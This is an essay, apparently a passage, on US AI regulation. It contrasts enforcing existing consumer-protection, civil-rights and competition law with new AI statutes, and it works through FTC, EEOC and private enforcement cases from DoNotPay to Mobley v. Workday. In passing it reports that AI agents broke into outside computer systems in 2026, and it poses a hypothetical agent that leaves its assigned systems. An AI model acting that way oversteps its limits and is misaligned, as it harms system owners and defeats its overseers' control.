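# "There is no AI exemption": enforcing existing law versus new AI statutes

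## What the agencies said in April 2023, and the laws they relied on

On 25 April 2023, four US federal agencies said that companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence must obey the same consumer-protection, civil-rights, credit and competition laws as everyone else. The shorthand for this position, "no AI exemption", comes from Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency and one of two that enforce competition law. It has since become the slogan of those who want the United States to govern AI through existing-law enforcement, which means applying statutes that Congress passed without AI in mind to AI products and the firms that make or use them. Others want AI-specific statutes, which impose duties because a product or decision involves AI. The most ambitious of these are frontier-model rules, which would require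 developers of the most capable models to run tests, submit to audits or report incidents. A person can consistently want both, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the older laws leave uncovered. It continued in autumn 2026, when Khan and her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, both argued that existing law applies to AI companies while members of Congress offered competing frontier-model bills.

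### The joint statement and the slogan

Khan signed the agencies' joint statement with three other officials. Rohit Chopra directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and other financial firms. Kristen Clarke led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, and Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination.

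In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues took the view that existing "legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" just as they apply to other practices. They defined "automated systems" as any software or algorithmic process, including AI, that automates workflows or helps people complete tasks or make decisions. That definition covers both a simple formula for ranking would-be tenants and a large neural network. The agencies could define the term this broadly because no legal duty depended on it. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whatever software it uses. Under an AI-specific statute, by contrast, who has to comply depends on how the statute defines AI.

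The officials traced unlawful discrimination to problems with a system's data, its opacity, and its design and use. Data can mislead when a sample leaves people out or records past bias, and a system can also use details that correlate with a protected trait, as a postcode may with race. Opacity makes unfairness hard to detect, since sometimes even the developer (the company that built the system) cannot tell how it reaches its results. Problems with design and use arise when a developer misjudges the setting in which a deployer (the company or public body that uses the system on customers, applicants or the public) will use it.

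Khan's sentence "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books" comes from her accompanying remarks, which the CFPB (2023) and the FTC printed in their press releases, and not from the joint statement itself. She also said it at a virtual press event that day, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will 'not hesitate to crack down'*. At the event she raised concerns other than bias. She worried that scammers could deceive people on a large scale, and that incumbents might "crush, absorb or otherwise unlawfully restrain new entrants", since a handful of firms already controlled the data, cloud services and computing power that AI start-ups need. Chopra made a narrower claim in *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, saying that there was "no exemption in our nation's civil rights laws" for new technologies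 that discriminate. The joint statement all four signed is closer to Chopra's version because its main subject is discrimination, whereas Khan's sentence applies equally to fraud and monopoly.

Neither the statement nor the slogan made new law. According to a note at its foot, the statement has no direct legal effect, creates no new rights or obligations, and cannot be enforced. The law firm WilmerHale's *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023) likewise concluded that the agencies had broken no new ground, and that they had tacitly acknowledged that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely in the near term. An agency therefore could not sue a company for violating the statement. It would have to prove every element of a violation of an older statute, as it would in a case that didn't involve software.

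On 4 April 2024 the departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor joined the original four agencies. The nine agencies' *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (Justice Department, 2024) kept the definition, the account of where discrimination comes from and the disclaimer. Its title now named competition and consumer protection as well as civil rights, which brought the document closer to Khan's slogan. It also reported that Justice Department lawyers were applying existing criminal and civil law to AI-enabled scams. Khan had repeated her line at an AI summit that January, where, according to the FTC, she added that the agency would look "upstream" for whichever company was driving or enabling a violation. That would let the agency pursue developers as well as deployers.

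### Deception and unfairness

Khan's agency, the FTC, relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Congress chose general terms and left the FTC and the courts to develop tests for applying them.

Under a policy statement the FTC adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. An advertiser also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a firm that advertises its chatbot as accurate on tax questions without having tested it risks liability under ordinary deception law.

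A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false claim. Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Suppose an AI budgeting app moves money between users' accounts and mistakenly triggers a $35 overdraft fee for each of 10,000 users. The total loss is $350,000, and the FTC has long treated a small harm to many people as substantial. Whether users could reasonably have avoided the fee depends on whether the app showed them each transfer in time to cancel it. The company might argue that automatic transfers save its other customers more than these users lost in fees. That argument is weak if a cheap balance check would have prevented the fees and kept the savings.

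In the joint statement, Chopra and colleagues cited FTC warnings that a company may break the FTC Act by making unsubstantiated claims about AI, by deploying AI before assessing and reducing its risks, or by using automated tools with discriminatory impacts. Unsubstantiated claims are a standard form of deception. Skipping a risk assessment is harder to treat as a violation, because the omission alone injures nobody and the FTC would need to show actual or likely harm. The warning about discriminatory impacts was the most open to legal challenge, since Section 5 of the Act does not mention discrimination. The FTC has since given up such cases as beyond its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

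TechTarget's *Federal agencies promise action against 'AI-driven harm'* quoted Khan telling reporters that control over data and computing power "can create the opportunity" for unfair methods of competition. The ban on such methods is also limited, because the opportunity alone is not a violation and the FTC has to point to something a firm did with its control.

### The duty to explain a refusal of credit

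The most concrete duty the agencies invoked comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB advised that a lender is not excused from this duty because its model is too complex, opaque or new to explain. A second circular, which the Justice Department restatement cites, added that the reasons must also be accurate.

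Suppose a lender's model weighs several hundred variables and gives an applicant a score of 31 when the pass mark is 40. The lender must tell the applicant which factors lowered the score most, such as a short employment record and high existing debt. Saying only that the score was too low does not satisfy the duty. If nobody at the company can identify those factors, the company cannot lawfully use the model to refuse people. Because the lender is responsible for explaining the model's decisions, it has a reason to buy models it can explain.

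The duty is still narrow, because a lender can give accurate reasons for the decisions of a biased model. Chopra cited a statistical analysis of two million mortgage applications in which algorithms were 80 percent more likely to deny Black families than white families with similar finances. Mortgage companies replied that the researchers lacked some of the data the algorithms use. That is a fair objection to the figure, since a missing variable could account for part of the gap. Chopra took the reply as proof of the underlying problem, because outsiders could not check it either. Letters explaining individual refusals do not settle whether a model is biased, because that requires comparing groups.

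### Discrimination with and without intent

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A worker can bring two kinds of claim under it. Disparate treatment means an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected trait, for instance by setting a screening tool to mark down women. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent and applies when a practice looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group and lacks adequate justification. Disparate impact matters more for AI, because a model trained on past hiring decisions can disadvantage women even if nobody intended it to.

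The disparate-impact theory goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win by leaving the burden of persuasion with the worker throughout. In 1991 Congress moved part of that burden to the employer and wrote the theory into Title VII. Burrows still thinks Title VII, passed in 1964, fits the new tools. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) wrote that the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

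### A hiring tool that passes 60 men and 40 women

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an AI tool that reads résumés selects 60 men and 40 women for interviews. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Federal agencies have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80.

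A rejected woman who sues must first prove that a particular practice caused the disparity. The ratio is evidence of this but is not conclusive, because it ignores sample size. With 200 applicants, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. If the tool had passed six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap. She must also tie the gap to the tool rather than another stage of hiring, which is easy here because the figures are the tool's own pass rates. If the tool's elements cannot be separated for analysis, she need not show which line of code is at fault, because the 1991 amendments let a court treat an inseparable process as one practice.

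The employer must then prove that the tool is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The usual evidence is a validation study, such as a comparison of past recruits' scores with their later performance. If the tool favours an unbroken work history, which more of the men have, but recruits with career breaks perform just as well, the employer will struggle to justify it. If the scores predict performance, the employer has probably met its burden, and the ratio of 0.67 does not by itself make the tool unlawful.

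The woman can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity. For example, a version of the tool that ignores career breaks might predict performance as accurately and pass 56 men and 50 women, a ratio of 0.89. An employer that refused this version would lose the case, but it could keep the original tool if it showed that the alternative predicted noticeably worse. The employer may not keep the tool unchanged and lower the pass mark for women, because the 1991 Act also bans different cut-off scores by sex or race. A developer can easily test alternatives by retraining a model without a variable and comparing the results. Applicants rarely have the model, though, and may need a court order to get it.

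The weight of each burden is now openly disputed. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's reading of the law pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Under the office's reading, employment practices are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker would have to show causation from the first pleading onward and provide specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. In the example, the employer might then need only a plausible explanation of why steady work history matters, without a validation study.

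The worry about incentives has some merit, because an employer who sees a ratio of 0.67 may be tempted to fix the number instead of the tool. But if any helpful practice can pass the test, little remains of the burden that Congress put on employers in 1991. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reported that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. Courts do not have to follow the opinion. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) stressed that it does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims.

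The four-fifths rule is probably in its last weeks as EEOC guidance. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel described the guidelines as still in effect, though it called the approach behind them unconstitutional. The EEOC has since planned to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had reached White House review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but the firm warns that such dates are aspirational. If the January date holds, the rule of thumb is still official at the start of December 2026.

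Its repeal would leave the three-step contest over the hiring tool in place, because that contest comes from the statute. The EEOC says it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule never bound a court. Employers would lose the official method for validating a test, which courts had long accepted as a way to prove business necessity. Ogletree Deakins considers it an open question whether judges will keep using that method without the agency's backing.

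## The case for enforcing the law as it stands

The simplest argument for enforcing existing law is that broad statutes rarely need rewriting when technology changes. Congress did not have to amend Title VII when employers moved from paper tests to résumé-screening software. Legislators who write AI-specific duties, by contrast, have to guess what developers will sell next. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 and rewrote it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect.

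Enforcers also do not need to wait for Congress. Courts presume that new civil duties apply only to future conduct, and the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so a statute passed in 2027 would do little about a break-in that happened in 2026. Khan also made a historical argument in a May 2023 essay. As Fortune (2023) reported, she pointed to antitrust actions from the 1960s onward that made large technology companies disclose closely guarded know-how. But such cases can be slow. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and did not drop the case until 1982.

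Khan returned to the subject on 13 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and a debate about new rules had begun. She wrote on X that law enforcers could already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products", and that discussion of new legal regimes should not distract from this (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). She worries partly that companies that keep hearing AI is unregulated may act as if it were.

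In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco under its general statute, partly because Congress had since passed several laws specifically about tobacco. If Congress enacted an AI statute that did not mention older laws, a developer could similarly argue that the FTC cannot regulate AI under its general statute. Drafters can block that argument with a sentence preserving existing law, so the precedent is a weak reason not to legislate.

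### Suspicion of rules the companies ask for

By autumn 2026 AI companies were asking Washington for both more safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law. They wanted the exemptions so that they could agree to limit development, which is legally risky now because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back output. Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also warned, at a Reuters event on 25 September, against listening only to incumbents about how they would like the government to regulate them.

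Alvaro Bedoya, a Democrat who served on the commission with Khan, was blunter. In a post Wright quoted, he called for "deep skepticism" of any attempt to get around antitrust law, given the industry's economics and the threat its leaders face from open models, which anyone can download and run. He thought the companies were using talk of human extinction to justify "a cartel of billionaire AI companies". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also called the request for an exemption a ruse.

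This suspicion is a better argument against an exemption than against safety rules. An exemption would free the companies from a constraint and let them settle the terms privately, while a duty to report break-ins would add a constraint. Safety rules can still favour incumbents. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $2 million audit that could bankrupt a start-up, so it matters whether a bill exempts small developers. A company's self-interest also does not show that its warnings are false, because whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is a technical question that the economics of the industry cannot settle.

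### The candy case and the AI race

If companies are not allowed to agree to slow down, something else has to stop them from copying the most reckless among them. Khan proposes using Section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition. In her September post, she argued that the ban covers developers who "pursue dangerous behavior" knowing that this may compel rivals to follow. She relied on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision.

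Keppel sold an assortment of 120 candies at a cent each, four of which had a cent hidden in the wrapper, so a lucky child got the candy free. Children preferred these packages to ordinary candy, and manufacturers who objected to selling children a gamble either lost trade or reluctantly copied it. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop. Keppel argued that a method open to every rival did not restrict competition, but the Supreme Court sided with the FTC. In the sentence Khan quoted, the Court condemned competing through a practice that takes business from rivals who feel "a powerful moral compulsion" not to adopt it, even if the practice is not a crime.

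Suppose a developer gains two months on its competitors by releasing an agent without testing whether it stays inside the computer systems assigned to it. A rival that is still running those tests loses customers, and then skips the tests too. The pressure is the same as in *Keppel*, because the careful firm loses sales. The FTC would have to prove that the skipped tests caused those losses. This was easy with candy, since children bought the packages for the gamble itself. Customers don't buy an AI agent because its maker skipped a test, so the FTC would need release dates, sales figures and internal messages to show that skipping the tests drew customers from the rival.

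Moral compulsion is harder to establish. By 1934, communities had long condemned gambling devices, and the justices stressed that Keppel was exploiting children who could not protect themselves. They expressly declined to say that the FTC could ban every unethical practice. AI developers have no similar consensus on how much testing is enough. A case over a safeguard that nearly every developer considers essential would be much stronger than a case against racing in general.

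In 1972 the Supreme Court relied on *Keppel* to confirm that the FTC could look beyond the letter and spirit of the antitrust laws. In 1984, however, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against makers of fuel additives who had adopted similar pricing practices without colluding. The court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. A developer can nearly always give a business reason for releasing sooner. The FTC could argue that the 1984 case involved no physical or security danger, but no court has considered that argument in an AI case.

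Even a win would have limited effect. The FTC cannot normally fine a company for a first violation of this ban, and it cannot prosecute anyone, so criminal charges against chief executives would have to come from prosecutors under other laws. An FTC order binds only the company it names. To bind the whole industry, the FTC would need a rule, and in 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the agency's rule against noncompete clauses, partly because the court found that the FTC had no power to make substantive competition rules. Khan's theory could plausibly support a case over one reckless release, but it is a poor way to control the pace of an industry.

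### Enforcement first, or enforcement instead

Khan wants new legislation as well as enforcement of existing law. "Congress needs to legislate," she said on television on 4 October 2026, in an interview covered in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She compared AI to railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. For the last two, Congress required companies to get approval before selling a new drug and a licence before running a reactor, rather than relying on punishing harm afterwards. Her comparisons suggest that she sees existing law as a minimum that applies while Congress works on something more demanding.

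Ferguson puts the burden of proof on those who want new laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he said at the Reuters event that Congress might consider new powers once consumer-protection and product-liability law had proved insufficient. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy shields its maker, arguing that nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what it was told to do. This is a stronger line on liability than he took in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's settlement with the AI writing company Rytr. Waiting for proof that existing law is insufficient makes sense for harms a court can put right, such as billing errors, but less sense when that proof would be a disaster.

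The two also differ over the voluntary accord that AI leaders signed at the White House on 29 September. President Trump called it "self-policing" and, asked whether it was binding, said it was "morally" so. Khan told ABC that social media companies had made a similar offer a decade earlier, and that it would be "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook". Zweifel-Keegan argued that the FTC could enforce the commitments. The FTC would use ordinary deception law, because a company that publicly promises a safeguard and does not provide it may mislead its customers. That works only if the promise is specific enough to break. Specific promises could also help Khan's *Keppel* theory, as evidence of what developers think they ought to do.

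Some free-market advocates cite existing law as a reason not to pass certain AI statutes. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer wrote that states are right to enforce "generally applicable laws" on fraud and harm to consumers, but should not build separate systems of rules for the design, training or deployment of AI models. A developer cannot sensibly make fifty versions of a chatbot, so the strictest large state would in practice set the rules for everyone. Purnell and Thierer do want one new law, and call on Congress to set a national framework that protects interstate commerce and speech from a patchwork of state rules.

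Trump had already taken up that cause. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, he directed the FTC's chair to explain in a policy statement when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Khan wants Section 5 to operate alongside newer statutes, whereas the order would use it to override some of them. In the order, Trump also called for legislation to preempt conflicting state laws. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), took that request as a sign that the order's drafters knew a policy statement could not override state laws.

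### One statute, two readings

The FTC's response to the order shows how much the application of a broad standard can depend on who runs the agency. On 1 July it issued a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by a vote of 2-0. Trump had dismissed the agency's Democratic commissioners, including Bedoya, in March 2025.

The FTC's premise is that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best possible output. Customers therefore expect accuracy, within the limits of the technology. On this theory, a developer that steers a system towards some other goal without saying so has misled them. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, explained that the FTC distinguishes this from "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce by mistake. A developer can also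 avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently. Compliance with a state law is no defence. The FTC's main example is the Colorado act, which it thinks could push developers to alter outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

In its announcement, the FTC said it was concerned about companies distorting AI outputs for undisclosed ideological ends and about a patchwork of state regulation. Ferguson added that public comments would help the agency form a policy that advances Trump's goal of American "global dominance" in AI. Part of the FTC's theory is sound, because ordinary deception law might well apply if a company sold a chatbot as politically neutral and secretly trained it to favour one party. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept this.

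Those groups object to extending false-advertising law to the content of answers. They argue that Section 5 lets the FTC stop a company from describing its product falsely, but that here the FTC would make the company rebuild the product or publish a disclaimer about its own ideology. They say this would violate the First Amendment, and they compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to meet the agency's standard of accuracy or print a warning. They also found no survey or complaint data behind the claim about what consumers expect. The FTC's footnotes quote xAI marketing its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic marketing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", so the two companies are making different promises to different customers.

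Their account of the Colorado law is also damaging. The law requires documentation from developers and notices to consumers, and it divides fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination law. The FTC has identified no state law that requires a company to deceive anyone.

The proposal also drew opposition from people who share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer warned of a "Pandora's Box" and told the FTC to deal with state burdens on interstate commerce without "algorithmic speech policing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also urged restraint in using Section 5. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), by contrast, wanted the FTC to enforce Section 5 vigorously against AI companies and to withdraw the proposal completely.

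In April 2023 the FTC warned that automated tools with discriminatory impacts might violate the FTC Act. Suppose the developer of the résumé tool makes its model ignore career breaks so that more women pass. Under the 2026 proposal, the developer might violate the same Act if it made this change for the sake of "equity", did not disclose it, and the scores became less accurate. The two positions are compatible if the revised tool predicts performance as well as before. If it predicts slightly worse, the developer's legal risk depends on who chairs the commission, even though Congress has not changed Section 5. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF pointed out that a later commission could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

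Courts limit this freedom, and Congress can too. A policy statement does not bind anyone, and since 2024 judges have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Keith Fentonmiller recalled in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that Congress curbed the FTC's powers after a 1978 plan to restrict television advertising to children. But both checks are slow, and a company may change its product to avoid an expensive investigation. The comment period on the FTC's statement closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

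Khan's *Keppel* theory is open to the same objection, since a chair hostile to safety filters could call the filters a harmful practice that rivals feel forced to copy. AI-specific statutes also depend on willing enforcers. An agency can fail to enforce a duty to report a break-in within three days, but it would struggle to interpret that duty as requiring the opposite. Khan told ABC News to take the FTC's new investigation of AI companies with "a huge grain of salt", because its chair had said that Trump alone decides what the agency does. If she is right, the case for enforcing existing law now rests heavily on state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can sue under other laws without the FTC's permission.

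## What enforcement has done since 2023

Since 2023, federal agencies, a state attorney general and private plaintiffs have used laws not written for AI to win money or changes in conduct from a "robot lawyer" service, a drugstore chain, a tutoring company, a tenant-screening firm and a student lender. But nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so judges ruled on few of the legal theories. The harm had often gone on for years before anyone acted, and the federal cases depended heavily on who was in office.

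### The robot lawyer

False claims about AI products have been the easiest target, and commissioners from both parties supported these cases. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. Three were against schemes that sold online stores supposedly boosted by AI. The FTC said one of them, Ascend Ecom, cost customers at least $25 million, and another, FBA Machine, cost them more than $15.9 million. Federal courts temporarily halted all three.

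The FTC's fourth target, DoNotPay, charged $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a customer who wanted to sue for assault could describe the incident to the chatbot only in a short phrase, which the service turned into a half-page demand letter. DoNotPay had hired no lawyers to check its output, and its staff had not tested most of the legal features. Its website displayed glowing praise credited to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young contributors.

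Because this was ordinary deception, the FTC did not have to explain how the model worked or find a customer who had lost a case because of it. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has reliable evidence, but it can still sell legal help. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges, and all five commissioners approved the final order in January 2025. Three years earlier, the company had promised the California Bar that it would drop the "robot lawyer" line, but it did not do so.

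Such cases continued after Ferguson became chair. In April 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that testing had found the detector 53 percent accurate on general text.

### Rytr and the fake reviews

Rytr, the fifth company in the 2024 sweep, sold a writing assistant with 43 templates for things like emails, blogs and story plots. It had not lied about its product, but one of the templates produced customer reviews. A user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a paragraph written as if by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less. The FTC's *Complaint* cited Rytr's own records, which showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in a single month for replica designer handbags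 and watches.

The FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the means to deceive, and with unfairness, arguing that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled without admitting either charge. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 required no payment but barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could still sell a general text generator that could write a review on request.

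Supporters and critics both thought the order mattered beyond Rytr. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to approve it, arguing that fake reviews were the foreseeable result of such a service. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others objected that the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do. The FTC (2024) replied that the order applied only to the facts of the case and that offering a review generator was not always illegal. It also rejected a request to make Rytr assess the impact of its AI services as beyond the scope of the case.

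The two Republican commissioners, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson traced the "means" theory to a 1922 case in which the Supreme Court held a clothing company responsible for false wool labels that misled shoppers, although retailers knew the labels were false. He accepted the theory for products that are deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, and for misleading sales material that a company passes to others who deal with the public.

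Ferguson thought a tool with honest uses was different. A consumer could use Rytr to draft a truthful review. Sony's video recorders also had lawful uses, and in 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who infringed copyright. Ferguson argued that, by the FTC's reasoning, makers of pencils and word processors would also be breaking the law. He would hold the seller of such a tool liable only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to deceive.

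Holyoak argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the unfairness charge rested on speculative injury, because the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a Rytr draft. She also argued that the FTC had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who reads an invented line about shedding might remember that her own dog now sheds more, and write a more useful review.

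The lack of even one posted review seriously weakened the case. Still, no honest reviewer needs 83,000 reviews of moving services, and a company whose records show that number has some reason to suspect fraud. The FTC never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, what the reviews were for. The FTC might have met Ferguson's test by matching some of the texts to reviews online and showing that Rytr ignored the pattern.

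Holyoak also warned that agencies can use settlements to advance legal theories a court would probably reject, and that other companies then change their behaviour for fear of similar charges. That is a fair criticism of much of the enforcement record. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, and a company of that size may settle a weak case because fighting it costs too much. It may therefore accept terms that go further than a court would have ordered.

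On 22 December 2025, the FTC voted 2-0 to cancel its order against Rytr. Ferguson and Mark Meador were by then the only two commissioners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) largely adopted the reasoning of the earlier dissents. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, had required the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reported that this was the first time the agency had acted on that instruction. Rytr had consented to the original order, so no court examined the FTC's theory at either stage.

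Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interpreted the decision as a move from policing tools that can produce fake reviews to policing the people who publish them. The FTC had also written to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The current commission is therefore unlikely to pursue the developer of a general-purpose model merely because someone could use the model for fraud. The risk rises once the developer has reason to know that a particular customer is doing so. A developer that monitors its users closely may therefore acquire knowledge that makes it liable. The words "reason to know" make it riskier to ignore what users do, but the FTC has not said how closely a developer must monitor them.

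### Rite Aid's cameras

The FTC had a stronger case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that used AI on its own customers, because the harm had already happened. From 2012 to 2020 the company ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores. The system compared shoppers with tens of thousands of images, many of them low quality, of suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers, and alerted staff to a match. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them followed shoppers, searched them, called the police or accused them in front of friends and family. CBS News reported that the system generated more than 900 alerts for one pictured person in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. In another case an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

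These facts fit the unfairness test well. Shoppers suffered real injuries, which they could not avoid because Rite Aid did not tell them about the cameras. An untested system that often misidentified people offered little benefit to outweigh those injuries. According to the FTC, the company also had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, asked its suppliers whether they had, or kept track of false matches afterwards. An AI-specific statute could impose these requirements before a retailer turns on such a system, whereas here the FTC cited the omissions only after they had led to injuries.

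Rite Aid settled the case in December 2023 by accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreeing to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC announced no payment to the shoppers. The ban changed little at Rite Aid, which told The Record that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order is now useful only as a warning to other retailers.

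False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. In 2023 the FTC could include that in an unfairness case. It has since given up disparate-impact cases, so it would probably leave it out of a similar complaint today.

### Hiring and housing

The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, is often called the agency's first settlement over AI in hiring, though the software was very simple. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed it to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified American applicants in early 2020. One of them, Wendy Pincus, discovered the rule when she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details and got an interview.

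The company denied wrongdoing in the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) and maintained that its tutors were contractors whom the age-discrimination law did not protect. It paid $365,000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, or at most about $1,800 per applicant. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, and most of its duties under the decree, such as training staff, apply only if it starts again. The case is weak evidence that older laws can handle machine learning, because a written age limit is direct proof of intent and a trained model rarely contains one.

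Private plaintiffs sued SafeRent, which sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. A landlord had rejected one of them, Mary Louis, a Black woman who paid part of her rent with a housing voucher. The score did not account for vouchers, which cover over 73 percent of the rent on average, according to her lawyers at Cohen Milstein. At that rate, a voucher holder would owe about $540 a month on a $2,000 apartment, and the government would pay the rest. The plaintiffs argued that leaving vouchers out had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Landlords could not adjust the score, which made it harder for SafeRent to blame them for the result.

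In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the fair-housing claim, although SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decisions. The company later settled for $2.275 million, about four times what DoNotPay and iTutorGroup paid combined. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reported that, for five years, landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not currently hold a voucher. SafeRent admitted no fault, and no court decided whether its scores complied with the law. The company still believes they do, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

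The most important unfinished case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, which is legally difficult because job-discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was never going to employ him.

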